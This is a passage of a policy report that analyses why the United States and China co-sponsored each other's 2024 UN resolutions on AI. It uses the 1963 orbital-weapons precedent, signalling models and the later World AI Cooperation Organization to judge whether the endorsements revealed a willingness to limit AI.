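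In 2024, by contrast, both governments saw AI as a source of economic and military strength, and in the July resolution they endorsed faster innovation. It's hard to find a broad AI capability that both would have been content to do without. The precedent applies better to narrow uses that would endanger a country's own people as well as its rival's, such as letting an AI system decide to launch nuclear weapons. The March and July resolutions don't cover such military uses.

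Checking was only partly possible in 1963. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *Outer Space Treaty*, the United States judged that its tracking systems could detect launches and objects in orbit. They couldn't show whether a particular satellite carried a warhead. The Space Review's *Bombs in orbit?* reports that in 1966 the Joint Chiefs warned that the country had no way to verify this. The Johnson administration went ahead because it believed that one hidden bomb would not change the military balance and that a force large enough to do so would be very hard to hide.

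In November 1967 the US defense secretary, Robert McNamara, announced that the Soviet Union had tested a part-orbital missile. He argued that the tests did not violate the new Outer Space Treaty, because the missile carried no warhead and came down before completing an orbit. The Space Review attributes this lenient reading largely to the administration's need for Soviet help with a treaty on the spread of nuclear weapons.

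Neither AI resolution gives governments a comparable way to check on each other, and ordinary surveillance would help less than it did with satellites. An outsider can estimate the size of a large data centre from images and power use, but can't tell what its owners are training there or how they will use it. A dangerous AI system may also be less visible than a large force of satellites, because its owner can easily copy a trained model and run it in many places.

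The 1963 case shows that rivals can begin with non-binding statements, use them to ask for reassurance, and later turn them into law. It is weaker evidence that the 2024 endorsements showed willingness to cooperate, because the two governments in 1963 had something specific to turn into law.

But the Assembly had already adopted a resolution on space in December 1961, less than two years before the ban on orbital weapons in Resolution 1884. In the earlier resolution, which it recalled in the opening lines of Resolution 1884, the Assembly expressed the belief that people should explore and use space only for "the betterment of mankind". That was about as vague as anything in the AI resolutions. Perhaps the 2024 texts are better compared with the 1961 one, as an early agreement on general aims that leaves the specific commitments for later.

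In July 2024, nobody could have ruled out that the AI resolutions would lead to firm commitments. But one successful case can't show how often vague resolutions do so, and the 1961 resolution on outer space probably did little to bring about the ban on nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet government still refused an agreement in October 1962. It agreed after the Cuban missile crisis, a test-ban treaty and an American decision to drop inspections. Roswell Gilpatric, the US deputy defense secretary, had also publicly named a weapon that the United States could build but would not. Neither government made a similar statement about AI when it co-sponsored the other's resolution in 2024.

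## The case that the endorsements were cheap talk

Gilpatric's promise about orbital weapons was informative because a government that wanted such weapons would have been reluctant to make it. It's much less clear that the 2024 endorsements were informative in this way. A sceptic would argue that a government with no intention of limiting its AI would have co-sponsored its rival's resolution just as readily as one open to limits, so co-sponsorship didn't reveal either government's intentions.

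Economists and political scientists study this kind of problem with signalling models, in which a receiver has to infer something the sender knows about itself, called the sender's type, from the sender's conduct. The two types here are a willing government, which would practise restraint in AI if its rival did, and an unwilling government, which wouldn't.

### A model with two types

Suppose that a government gains *r*, mostly in reputation, and loses *c* by co-sponsoring its rival's resolution. If it doesn't sign, it gains and loses nothing. An unwilling government may lose more by signing, because it has more plans that the text could obstruct and more reason to fear charges of hypocrisy. A government of either type, willing or unwilling, signs if *r* is greater than its own *c*.

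If *r* exceeds both costs, both types sign, and if it is below both, neither does. Game theorists call it pooling when both types make the same choice, and an observer then learns nothing about a government's type. If *r* lies between the willing government's cost and the unwilling government's, only the willing one signs. The types then separate, and an observer can tell which type a government is by whether it signed.

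If *r* is 5 and the burden of signing is 1 for a willing government and 2 for an unwilling one, both sign. A tougher text that raised only the unwilling government's burden to 8 would stop only that government from signing, while one that raised both burdens to 8 would stop both. So a more demanding text makes endorsements more informative only if it is more demanding for the unwilling government in particular, for example because it rules out something that only that government wants to do.

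In the strict sense, cheap talk means that *c* is zero for both types. The sceptic's argument requires only that an unwilling government's cost was below *r*, which is plausible for non-binding texts that cover only civilian AI and let each government judge its own systems.

In the closest published model, from Martin (2010) in *International Institutions*, one state decides whether to join an international institution, and a second state then decides whether to cooperate with the first. The first state may be reliable and keep its side of the bargain, or unreliable and cheat. Joining is equally burdensome for both types, but a reliable state gains more from the cooperation that follows, so it will accept a greater burden to join.

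To put illustrative numbers on this, suppose that a reliable state gains 10 by cooperating and an unreliable one gains 6 by cheating, after any punishment. If entry costs 8, only the reliable state joins, and if it costs 12, neither does. If it costs 4 and the second state is fairly trusting, both types join and the second state risks exploitation. (A more suspicious second state would cooperate only some of the time, and the unreliable state would then join only some of the time.)

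Martin's institution can also punish members that break their commitments, and even her reliable state would cheat without that punishment. The General Assembly could not punish a government for ignoring either AI resolution, and co-sponsoring one took little more than filling in a form.

### How much an observer should change its mind

Real governments are less predictable than the ones in these models. Either a willing or an unwilling government might refuse to sign for some unrelated reason. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, allows for this. The numbers below are illustrative, not estimates of American or Chinese intentions.

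An observer starts by thinking there is a 0.30 probability that its rival is willing. It expects a willing government to sign with probability 0.95 and an unwilling one with probability 0.85. Out of 1,000 such governments, 300 would be willing, and 285 of those would sign. Of the 700 unwilling ones, 595 would sign. So 285 of the 880 signatories would be willing:

P(willing, given a signature) = (0.30 × 0.95) / (0.30 × 0.95 + 0.70 × 0.85) = 0.285 / 0.880 ≈ 0.32

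The signature raises the observer's belief by only about two percentage points. A refusal would have lowered it much more, from 0.30 to about 0.13, because only 15 of the 120 governments that refused would be willing.

By the same calculation, a signal that willing governments send with probability 0.60 and unwilling ones with probability 0.10 would raise the observer's belief to 0.72. A willing government is less likely to send this signal than to co-sponsor a resolution, but the observer learns far more from it because an unwilling government would rarely send it.

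People can also learn only a limited amount from an event they expected. In the co-sponsorship example, the observer had thought a signature was 88% likely. Even if all 300 willing governments had been among the 880 that signed, the observer's belief that a signatory was willing could have risen only to 0.34.

This may be too harsh on the 2024 endorsements, since China's signature in March wasn't assured. Axios treated it as a scoop. An observer who had thought it only 50% likely could, in principle, have raised their probability that China was willing from 0.30 to as much as 0.60. But a surprising signature isn't necessarily strong evidence of willingness. If people had mainly doubted that China would help *any* American initiative, they learned something about that, but a willing and an unwilling China might still have been about equally likely to sign. If those probabilities were 0.55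 and 0.48, for instance, the observer's estimate would rise only to 0.33.

A small change in belief may still matter if the observer is close to a decision. In Martin's model, the second state should cooperate if the probability that the other is reliable exceeds *d* / (*b* + *d*), where *b* is its gain from mutual cooperation and *d* is its loss if the other cheats. This threshold is 0.50 if the gain and loss are equal, and 0.67 if the loss is twice the gain. A belief of 0.72 is above both thresholds, and a belief of 0.32 is below both. A government that feared falling permanently behind in AI would presumably have a higher threshold still.

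Repeated endorsements would strengthen the evidence of a government's intentions only slowly. With the probabilities in the first example, it would take eight signatures to raise belief above one half, assuming each were an independent test of those intentions. The signatures probably wouldn't be independent, because a government that signs one undemanding text for its reputation is likely to sign the next for the same reason.

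Governments also have a reason to sign if others would think much worse of them for refusing. Avoiding that suspicion becomes part of *r*, and an unwilling government has at least as much reason to avoid it as a willing one. The expectation that everyone will sign can therefore sustain itself. But a willing government can be missing from a list for innocent reasons, as Mexico's absence from the March list suggests. The more often this happens, the less informative an American or Chinese refusal would have been, and the frequency used in the example is only an assumption.

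### Four ways to make a signal costly

If an unwilling government can sign too easily for its signature to be convincing, a willing one can send a costly signal instead. Fearon (1997), in *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, distinguished two kinds. A state can sink costs by doing something expensive at the outset, such as mobilising troops, or tie its hands by arranging to suffer later if it doesn't follow through. A leader can tie his hands, for example, by making a public commitment that voters will punish him for breaking. Political scientists call this punishment an audience cost.

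Quek (2020), in *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms*, added two methods to Fearon's two by separating when a state incurs a cost from whether that cost depends on its later actions. In Fearon's methods, a state incurs sunk costs immediately, whatever it does later, and tied-hands costs later, only if it breaks its word. Quek's instalment costs fall due in the future whatever the state does, like the upkeep of a foreign military base. A state incurs reducible costs immediately but can recover some or all of them by keeping its word. Quek's example is a government that builds bomb shelters, which will reduce its losses if it carries out a threat to fight.

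*Decoding Intentions* (2023), by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner, applies these four mechanisms to AI. It was published by CSET, a centre for research on technology and security at Georgetown University. The table gives one of the paper's examples for each mechanism, along with the results of experiments that Quek ran online with 1,707 American adults in 2017. Participants read that one country had threatened another with war over territory, and that the threat had cost the first country nothing, a little (2 out of 10) or a lot (10). They then rated how likely that country was to carry out the threat, from 0 to 6.

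| Mechanism | When the state pays | Example in AI | Average rating at zero, low and high cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sunk costs | Now, whatever it does later | Large investments in facilities for testing AI | 3.42, 2.99, 4.27 |
| Tied hands | Later, if it breaks its word | Public commitments to test AI models | 4.45, 4.18, 4.91 |
| Instalment costs | Later, whatever it does | Sustained verification of AI systems | 4.00, 3.85, 4.35 |
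| Reducible costs | Now, with money back if it keeps its word | Investment in AI models that people can interpret | 3.11, 4.04, 4.95 |

Participants found a low-cost threat no more credible than a free one for three of the four mechanisms, the exception being reducible costs. If governments react the same way, a small cost to the co-sponsor would have added little to the credibility of its signature, unless it could recover that cost through restraint. But the experiments involved ordinary citizens and threats of war, and a foreign ministry might judge a rival's promise to cooperate quite differently.

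By co-sponsoring the other's resolution, each government lent prestige to a rival and used its diplomats' time on the text. But a government would have done this whether or not it was willing to limit its own AI. An unwilling government might even have been readier to do it, since a cooperative image is more useful to a government that plans to compete hard.

The strongest reason to doubt the sceptic is the mechanism of tied hands. CSET includes "votes in multilateral bodies" among its examples of this mechanism, and co-sponsoring a resolution is at least as public as voting for it. Other governments can cite the text against a co-sponsor for years. Fu did something like this on the day the Assembly adopted the July resolution, when he used it to argue against the American investment rules.

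Fu's complaint also shows why this mechanism was weak in 2024. A promise constrains a government only if others can recognise a breach and penalise it. The United States could answer Fu with its own reading of the text, and he could quote no passage against the speed or scale of American AI development. China could similarly have built larger models or bought more chips without contradicting anything it had signed. Even the human rights paragraph of the March resolution lets each government judge its own systems.

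Even if the text had been clearer, it isn't obvious who would have punished a breach. Yoder (2026), in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining*, argues that voters, particularly those who favour a tough line, are more likely to punish a leader for backing down from a threat than for breaking a cooperative promise to an adversary. He cites experiments in which audience costs for assurances were weaker than for threats, or absent. An ally could punish the offender instead, but probably wouldn't if it distrusted the same adversary.

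The evidence is mixed. *Demonstrating Restraint* (Patell and Guest, 2026), a paper on how the United States could reassure its rivals about AI, cites a survey experiment in which audience costs did make assurances credible. But audience costs also have to be large. *Designing Signals for Deterrence* (Sawada, Boleslavsky and colleagues, 2026) finds that studies often detect audience costs, but there is less evidence that they are typically large enough to bind a government. In the paper's model of deterrence, small audience costs don't stop insincere states from bluffing, so the result is again pooling, where sincere and insincere states send the same signal, or something close to it.

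Co-sponsors took on few instalment costs in 2024, since they accepted no reporting, inspections or annual payments. China or the United States could have created such a cost by pledging a fixed sum each year for training in developing countries. That would mainly have shown a commitment to international development, because a government can fund courses abroad and still race ahead on AI at home.

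The endorsements also involved nothing like a reducible cost, which would have required a government to hand over something valuable that it could recover only by practising restraint. Patell and Guest discuss such an arrangement, in which a country places assets in escrow and forfeits them if it breaks its commitment, but they acknowledge that it would be largely unprecedented.

The weakness of the 2024 signal is a reason not to infer willingness from it, but it isn't a reason to infer that either government was unwilling or had something to hide. Fearon argued that if a determined state can make a strong threat at no disadvantage to itself, a half-hearted threat suggests that the state isn't very determined. Yoder shows why this reasoning doesn't carry over to reassurance. The most convincing ways to reassure a rival, such as cutting one's forces, can leave even a peaceful state exposed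 to that rival or to someone else. A willing government might therefore have started with a signature because stronger steps looked dangerous.

### What a free message can convey

The sceptic's argument so far depends on an unwilling government wanting to send the same message as a willing one, which is true of only some messages. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of a company hiring a woman named Sally. The company wants to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an easier one if it is low, but only Sally knows which it is. If she would be happier in the job that suits her, she has no reason to lie, and the company can believe her even though she could just as easily lie. If she wants the demanding job regardless, because it pays better, she will always claim high ability, so the company learns nothing from what she says.

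A useful test of a claim is whether the speaker would want it believed only when it is true. Farrell and Rabin call this condition "self-signaling". The claim "we would limit our AI if you limited yours" fails the test because even an unwilling government would want its rival to believe it, since the rival might then slow down first. Like the Sally who wants the better-paid job, that government has a reason to make the claim even if it is false, so the claim is weak evidence of willingness.

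"We want to keep talking to you about AI" is a more credible message. A government that didn't want further talks would gain less from claiming to want them, since it would receive more invitations and proposals and then have to turn them down. It might still make the claim to impress third countries, so the message could be insincere. But it is consistent with the two governments' decision to hold the Geneva talks in May 2024.

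By co-sponsoring, a government could also credibly signal that it found the text tolerable and didn't plan to fight over it at the UN, because endorsing the principles would have weakened any case it later made against them. Each government could also show that it accepted the General Assembly as a place to discuss civilian AI, and that their rivalry over chips didn't rule out working together on development. This information is modest, but diplomats need it when they decide what to propose next.

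A vague message can be informative even when the sender's and receiver's interests only partly agree. Crawford and Sobel (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, showed that a sender who wants the receiver to believe something slightly different from the truth can credibly report only the range in which the truth lies. The ranges become wider as the two parties' interests diverge, until no message is informative.

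Wolitzky (2024), *Lecture 4* of an MIT economics course, gives a simple version. Suppose a government's willingness to practise restraint lies between 0 and 1, with every value equally likely at the start, and each government wants its rival to think it 0.1 more willing than it is. The rival couldn't believe an exact figure, because every government would exaggerate. But it could believe a message of "low" for anything under 0.3 or "high" for anything above, and would take these to mean about 0.15 and 0.65. A government at exactly 0.3 wants the rival to think 0.4, which is equally far from both estimates, so it is indifferent between the messages. Every other government prefers the accurate message. If governments wanted to exaggerate by 0.25 or more, the rival couldn't believe even these two messages.

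Precise assurances might have been less believable, so the vagueness of the AI resolutions isn't in itself evidence of bad faith. But governments probably have a strong incentive to exaggerate their willingness to show restraint, because a government that fears losing a race wants its rival to think it much more cooperative than it is. Even a vague claim of willingness is informative only if some governments choose not to make it. If willing and unwilling governments alike sign the resolution, signing doesn't show which are willing.

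A government can sometimes get round this problem by choosing between issues. In another of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and a customer who will buy at most one. The seller doesn't mind which one sells, so he has no reason to lie about which is better, and his advice raises the chance of a sale from one half to two thirds. Trager's *Multi Dimensional Diplomacy* (2024) applies related ideas to talks between states. In Yoder's summary of the model, a state that admits it cares less about one issue gives up its chance of getting its way on that issue, which makes its claim to care about the other more believable.

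The United States and China gave up nothing of this kind by co-sponsoring, because each supported both resolutions. Fu revealed more about China's priorities when he singled out one American policy to attack. Yoder also doubts that states often reveal their priorities when they are trying to reassure each other, since a state with hostile aims wants to hide which issues matter to it.

It would still be wrong to ignore the endorsements altogether. In theory, a listener can always treat cheap talk as meaningless, and the speaker then has no reason to make it informative. Farrell and Rabin think this poorly describes people who share a language. They suggest that people start from the usual meaning of the words and then ask, "Why would she want me to think that?" For the 2024 endorsements, a reasonable answer is that each government wanted its rival to think it was open to further contact on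 AI, and wanted everyone to think it was responsible. Each had more reason to believe that its rival was open to contact than that its rival was responsible.

### If power or intentions change

Even if the endorsements revealed something about what both governments intended in 2024, they wouldn't establish what either government would do later. Patell and Guest describe two reasons for doubt, which they call the power shift problem and the type shift problem.

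They use "restraint" more narrowly than this report does. For them, it means that the United States would not use dominance in AI to threaten its rivals' survival, even if it could. A country could keep that promise while developing every AI system it wanted, so their restraint need not limit AI itself. The two problems they describe also apply to broader promises, though less severely where neither country can expect to dominate.

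The power shift problem is that how a state behaves under today's constraints may be a poor guide to how it will behave once it is stronger. In Patell and Guest's hardest case, where one country is certain to gain overwhelming power through AI, sunk costs and instalment costs both fail as signals. An aggressive state has more to gain than a restrained one from avoiding an attack while it is still vulnerable, so it will send any costly signal the restrained state would send. In the terms of the model above, *r* is larger for the unwilling type. Tied hands also fail if the country becomes so strong that it no longer cares what others think.

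Yoder describes a milder version of this problem from before the AI rivalry. In the early 2000s, China mostly cooperated with institutions led by the United States, and American observers couldn't tell whether this reflected its aims or its relative weakness. Even if China had wanted to overturn those institutions, it would have cooperated while it was growing. In 2024, China had less access than the United States to the most advanced AI chips, so it had reasons to cooperate that might weaken if it caught up. The same doubt applies to the United States, which may have cooperated because it was unsure how long its lead would last.

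The type shift problem is that a willing government may become unwilling. In most signalling models, a sender's type is fixed, but officials leave, elections bring in new leaders and leaders change their minds. The United States was due to elect a president four months after the July resolution, which would have weakened even a good signal. Suppose the stronger signal described earlier had raised an observer's belief to 0.72, and that a willing government has a one in five chance each year of becoming unwilling, while an unwilling one never becomes willing. After three years without further evidence, belief should have fallen to about 0.37.

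Patell and Guest class private diplomatic assurances as cheap talk, but they don't dismiss diplomacy. A rival that is unsure whether it faces any danger may need only a little reassurance, and officials who keep stressing the same aims provide some evidence that they mean it. Talks also create the contacts through which governments can negotiate more demanding commitments and check that they are kept. Above all, regular contact can show that a government's intentions haven't changed since the last meeting, so the 2024 endorsements could have served this purpose only if both governments had kept renewing them.

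## The case that both governments were competing for developing countries' support

Each government may have co-sponsored its rival's resolution mainly to win over developing countries, or at least to avoid disappointing them. The list of co-sponsors was public, and developing countries make up most of the General Assembly's 191 members besides the United States and China. Co-sponsoring could therefore influence them even if the rival government learned little from it.

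A government has reason to co-sponsor a rival's resolution when it offers developing countries something they want, such as training or safer AI systems, and the Assembly is sure to adopt it. If the government demands a vote, it will lose and look hostile to development. If it stays silent, the rival keeps all the credit. By co-sponsoring, it shares the credit and can later describe the resolution as partly its own.

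Co-sponsoring a rival's resolution also makes a government harder to attack. In July 2024 Bloomberg called the Chinese resolution "largely symbolic" and said it mattered mostly for the US-Chinese rivalry, in which each government was trying to write the rules for AI and "portray the other as a destabilizing force". That portrayal is less convincing if the government being criticized has co-sponsored its critic's resolution.

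A difficulty for this argument is that most governments suffered no obvious harm from not co-sponsoring. Russia never co-sponsored the American text, and nothing suggests that developing countries held this against it. The argument therefore has to be that not co-sponsoring is worse for a government that claims to lead. The United States and China both claimed this, and the Associated Press, in a report carried by ABC News, concluded that they were "determined to be key players" in shaping AI. China also had its own forthcoming draft to consider in March.

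### What developing countries were asking for

Many developing countries had been left out of earlier agreements on AI. In 2024 a UN advisory body found that 118 countries, overwhelmingly developing ones, belonged to none of the major international initiatives on governing AI (Mills, *UN Pushes AI Governance as China Courts Developing Nations*, 2026). Richer governments had preferred smaller groups such as the G7. Axios' *U.S. is leading "AI for good" push at UN* (2023) reports that they had avoided the UN as a forum for AI because it was so divided.

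Developing countries wanted a say in the rules as well as access to the technology. In August 2025 Iraq's delegate spoke for the Group of 77 and China, their main bloc at the UN. According to the UN press summary, he asked for "full inclusion of developing countries in shaping the future of AI governance" and stressed national sovereignty. He also warned other governments not to mistake the bloc's flexibility in negotiations for a compromise on its principles. China isn't formally a member of the group but usually negotiates alongside it, an advantage the United States doesn't have.

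### China's campaign

China began seeking developing countries' support before either resolution. *The UN General Assembly Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution* notes that Xi introduced the Global AI Governance Initiative at the Belt and Road Forum in October 2023. The forum is for countries that take part in China's programme of loans and construction abroad, which suggests that they were Xi's intended audience.

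The initiative is a statement of principles. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation*, from a European project that follows technical standards in China, highlights two of them: respect for national sovereignty in the use of AI, and the development of AI as a global public good under the UN, which would help to close the gap between rich and poor. China pledged no money in the initiative and created nothing for other states to join.

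After the Assembly adopted the July resolution, Xinhua wrote that it "fully embodies the core principles" of Xi's initiative. This was an exaggeration, since the resolution also contains a good deal of American language, but it shows how China wanted other governments to see the text. Governments that accepted that description would see US co-sponsorship as support for a Chinese programme.

Fu spoke mostly about developing countries that day. He told the Assembly that most people in them couldn't yet "truly access, use and benefit from AI", and told reporters that the gap between North and South was widening. Razdan's South China Morning Post article, *China-led resolution on artificial intelligence passes in United Nations General Assembly*, called the adoption a "diplomatic win for Beijing".

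China followed the resolution with two modest steps. In September 2024 Wang Yi presented an action plan on AI capacity-building in New York, and China promised to hold ten training programmes, mainly for developing countries, by the end of 2025. Such programmes can teach officials about AI but can't supply chips or electricity. In December China and Zambia convened a "group of friends" on AI capacity-building, the UN's term for an informal group of states that share an interest but take on no duties. Zambia had been among the first sponsors of both AI resolutions, so its role in the group doesn't show that it had chosen China over the United States.

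In Geneva in July 2026, AI centres from Africa, Asia, Europe, Latin America and the Caribbean launched a capacity-building network with UN support. According to *Global Network of Centers for Exchange and Cooperation on AI Capacity Building* (Zong, 2026), a centre at Fudan University in Shanghai represented China and helped to develop the network. The network may prove useful, but the number of people the centres train will be a better measure of its usefulness than the launch.

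### The World AI Cooperation Organization

The most ambitious part of the campaign is the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO), which China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed in July 2025. For a year no country formally announced that it would join, according to The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026). Zhao's *China welcomes wider participation in global AI cooperation body* (2026) reports that Wang Yi was still inviting "all parties" in June 2026. On 16 July, 29 countries including China signed the founding agreement in Shanghai.

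China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes an independent intergovernmental organisation that will promote cooperation on AI and keep its development "beneficial, safe and fair". A council will make decisions and a secretariat in Shanghai will carry them out. SESEC lists three priorities for the organisation: building capacity through training, joint research and policy exchanges; matching countries that need AI with those that can supply it; and supporting the UN's work on AI and development.

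Xi opened a conference in Shanghai the next day and presented WAICO as China's answer to "the call of the Global South", according to Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026). UN Secretary-General António Guterres told the same audience that WAICO was a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative.

WAICO's stated aims draw on both 2024 resolutions. They include a "non-discriminatory environment for AI development", which is close to the phrase Fu used against American investment rules, and "safe, secure, ethical and trustworthy AI", which adds "ethical" to the American phrase. By co-sponsoring each other's resolutions, the two governments helped make these phrases shared language, and China has since made more use of them.

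Eight more countries joined soon after the ceremony, and SESEC lists the 37 members by region:

| Region | Members | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Asia, including Russia | 16 | China, Indonesia, Iran, Pakistan, Vietnam |
| Africa | 13 | Algeria, Ethiopia, Kenya, South Africa, Zambia |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | 5 | Brazil, Cuba, Venezuela |
| Europe | 3 | Belarus, Georgia, Serbia |

A centre linked to the Chinese government estimated that the members have nearly half of the world's land and people. That estimate is slightly high, and Russia and China account for much of the land and China for much of the population. No G7 or European Union member has joined, nor have India, Nigeria or Mexico.

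Brazil, Kenya, South Africa and Zambia are members, and all four were among the first sponsors of the American resolution in March 2024. They evidently saw no need to choose between the two powers. If many developing countries think this way, neither government can win their exclusive support, and each has to keep offering them something.

More than 140 countries co-sponsored the July resolution, but fewer than 40 had joined WAICO by late 2026. The gap isn't surprising, because joining requires a country to sign an agreement and then approve it at home. China's legislature ratified the agreement on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Gives First Approval to World AI Cooperation Agreement* (2026) put the number of founding members at 38 and said China was the first to approve. WAICO was still preparing for full operations,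 so by then China had delivered a treaty, a headquarters and a list of members, but little of the help the organisation exists to provide.

### American outreach

The United States started from a weaker position with developing countries. It went to the UN after critics complained that earlier AI agreements had left those countries out, according to Data Center Knowledge's *United Nations Adopts U.S.-Led Resolution To Safely Develop AI* (2024). The same report said the resolution was meant to assert American leadership on AI when the Biden administration was trying to expand its influence at the UN. Axios' *U.S. wins China's support on AI human rights vote* (2024) called the resolution the first major effort to engage the Global South on AI.

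The US seems to have written its resolution with developing countries in mind. The text the Assembly adopted is about how safe AI could speed up progress towards the UN's development goals, though an American resolution on safe AI could have been mainly about testing and misuse. In their note on the resolution, the legal scholars describe this link with development as its main novelty among the many existing statements of AI principles.

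Developing countries had asked for language on AI's threat to jobs, and the adopted text encourages governments to limit the harm to workers, particularly in developing countries. Sullivan listed "equitable access" first among the things the resolution would promote, ahead of managing risks and protecting privacy. Harris said that the benefits of past technological revolutions had too often gone to a few while others bore the harm.

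The March resolution did not satisfy everyone in its intended audience. In *UNGA adopts first resolution on Artificial Intelligence*, written for the South Centre, the developing countries' think tank, Munoz Tellez (2024) argued that it didn't adequately cover capacity-building, the digital divide or the unfair exploitation of data. She also wrote that it called for more financing without proposing how to secure it, and that it overlooked open-source development, which she considered one of the best ways to reduce AI's risks.

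China's July resolution addressed two of her complaints, at least on paper, because it was entirely about capacity-building and mentioned open-source AI. It was no better on funding than the American one. The American resolution had left China an opportunity to win developing countries' support, and by July the United States could either leave capacity-building to China or join in.

The United States co-sponsored the Chinese resolution and then claimed some of the credit for it. The day after the resolution was adopted, Nate Evans, the spokesperson for the American mission, said it "was negotiated so it would further the vision and approach" of the American resolution adopted in March. Oneindia's *UN Adopts Resolution with China and US Support* paraphrased this more mildly, as a statement that the Chinese text was in line with the American vision. Evans's own words also implied that the United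 States had helped shape the text.

The US spokesperson may have been right that the July resolution built on the March one, since it repeats some of the wording. But he had an incentive to describe a rival's success as an extension of his own government's work, and nobody outside the talks can check the claim without the earlier drafts. His statement makes more sense as a message to other countries than to China, whose diplomats already knew what had happened in the negotiations.

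The United States also offered more tangible help. In September 2024, two days before Wang Yi presented China's action plan, Secretary of State Antony Blinken announced a partnership with eight technology companies to bring AI to developing countries. The partnership promised more than $100 million in support for computing access, training and local data. It's unclear how much of this arrived. In 2025 the Trump administration closed USAID, the main American aid agency, and its AI Action Plan emphasized exporting American AI to allies and partners.

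The administration kept competing with China, but largely stopped doing so through the UN. *What the UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Reveals*, by the Washington policy institute CSIS, notes that the plan lists countering Chinese influence in international governance bodies as a policy action. CSIS thought the administration intended to minimise the role of those bodies rather than lead them.

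### How analysts on each side describe the contest

CSIS argues that China's leaders see AI governance through the UN as a chance to weaken American leadership and gain soft power, especially as the United States withdraws from international discussions. SESEC, more cautiously, sees WAICO as the product of years of Chinese effort to build an alternative to existing rules, but leaves open whether members will have real influence or will end up adopting Chinese-led standards. Their adoption of those standards would benefit China commercially as well as diplomatically, since a country that builds its systems to Chinese standards will probably find it easier to keep buying from Chinese companies.

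Chinese accounts agree that there is a contest but disagree about what China wants from it. *World AI Cooperation Organisation established in Shanghai*, a 2026 digest of Chinese commentary, contrasts a Chinese-led path of open-source, inclusive development with an American one of export controls. CGTN's *World AI Conference* reports that Chen Zhimin, a vice president of Fudan University, said at a forum during the Shanghai conference that the university's new reports would present the "stands of China and the Global South". Fudan also released an index that rates AI governance from the Global South's point of view and started a programme for visiting scholars.

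Chen's phrase implies that China and developing countries want the same thing. They often do when it comes to access to technology, but they may differ on who sets the standards. The countries that signed up with both powers seem to be avoiding a choice between them.

### What the contest implies about restraint

Competition for influence explains several details better than mutual reassurance does. Fu thanked the United States but also criticized its investment rules, which would be an odd way to reassure a rival. Doing both makes more sense if he was telling developing countries that China works with everyone and that American policy would divide the world.

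Competing for developing countries' support doesn't show that either government was unwilling to limit its own AI. A government open to limits would also have co-sponsored, because it would need many of those countries to accept any wider agreement and would worry about companies moving dangerous work to countries that stayed out. An unwilling government would have co-sponsored because it wanted developing countries' markets and votes.

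In the signalling model, the reward for co-sponsoring came from third countries and was about the same for both types of government. Both types were therefore likely to co-sponsor, an outcome called pooling, in which case co-sponsorship would not reveal a government's type.

Competing for developing countries' support could make it harder for both governments to restrain AI development. These countries mostly asked for more AI, sooner and on better terms, and a government that slowed down would have less to offer them. The Group of 77 also wanted governance that takes account of AI's social and ethical effects, though. If developing countries made their support depend on limits for the most powerful systems, the competition would push both governments towards restraint, but there is little sign that developing countries have done this.

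If the two governments were competing for developing countries' support, we would expect them to endorse each other's texts when those countries were watching and liked the content. Evidence that they were just as ready to cooperate on subjects those countries cared little about would weaken this explanation. One such case is Biden and Xi's agreement on nuclear weapons in November 2024, which offered developing countries no help with AI. It shows that the two governments sometimes cooperated for other reasons, but not that those reasons led them to co-sponsor the resolutions.

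In 2025 and 2026, the United States opposed AI texts that most UN members supported, though the audience of developing countries was much the same as in 2024. So that audience can't have been enough by itself to lead the United States to co-sponsor China's resolution. The Biden administration must have cared more about developing countries' support than its successor did, or have had some further reason to co-sponsor.

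The best test of this explanation would be the two governments' internal papers from the spring of 2024. The papers would support it if officials mainly discussed how Brazil or Kenya would react to a failure to co-sponsor, but it would probably be wrong if they focused on what the rival government would conclude about their intentions.

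## What signing cost each government

Those papers aren't public, but most of what a government could have lost by signing is visible from outside. It could have spent money, run legal risks, given up a policy, accepted wording it disliked, drawn criticism at home or given its rival prestige. Both resolutions would have passed anyway, so the only losses that count are those a government would have avoided by letting the text pass without co-sponsoring it.

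### Money and legal risk

Neither signature obliged anyone to spend money. The resolutions specify no sums, and each government chose freely what help to offer developing countries afterwards. China has spent some money on such help. Lawfare describes its workshops and other practical projects, at a time when the United States was struggling to keep its own AI diplomacy going. But China did this because it had decided to lead on capacity-building, and it would have had the same reasons if neither government had signed the other's text.

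The legal risk was slight too, because neither resolution is binding. The International Court of Justice did say, in a 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, that Assembly resolutions can sometimes help to prove a rule of customary law, which arises from what states generally do and believe the law requires of them. A lawyer might therefore cite the March resolution's call to stop using AI systems that can't comply with human rights law. But China added little to this risk by co-sponsoring the text, since the lawyer could cite it almost as easily against Russia, which only let it pass.

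### American controls on chips and investment

The United States had more to lose in policy. It had restricted China's access to the most advanced AI chips since October 2022, and a year later it extended the controls to chips that Nvidia had redesigned to fit within the original limits. On 29 March 2024, eight days after the General Assembly adopted the American resolution with China's support, the Commerce Department issued a further revision, mainly corrections and clarifications. If China hoped that co-sponsorship would lead the United States to ease the controls, there was no visible sign of it. Geopolitechs' *Wang Yi at UN*, from a newsletter on technology and geopolitics, notes that China backed the resolution despite these controls and the limits on investment.

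The investment limits are the better test because of their timing. In August 2023 President Biden ordered restrictions on American investment in Chinese technology. Nichols, reporting for Reuters, described it as part of a broader push to stop American know-how from helping China to "dominate global markets". On 21 June 2024 the Treasury published its detailed proposal, which would ban some American investments in Chinese AI, computer chips and quantum computing and require investors to report others. Within ten days the United States had co-sponsored a Chinese resolution calling for a "non-discriminatory business environment".

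After thanking the United States at his press conference on 1 July, Fu said that China was "firmly opposed to these sanctions", meaning the investment rule, according to Lederer. Zhang also quoted him as saying that the American actions didn't "align with that principle", meaning an inclusive business environment. In the remarks that reporters quoted, Fu accused the United States of falling short of a principle, but never of breaking a commitment. The resolution's wording would support little more than this milder charge.

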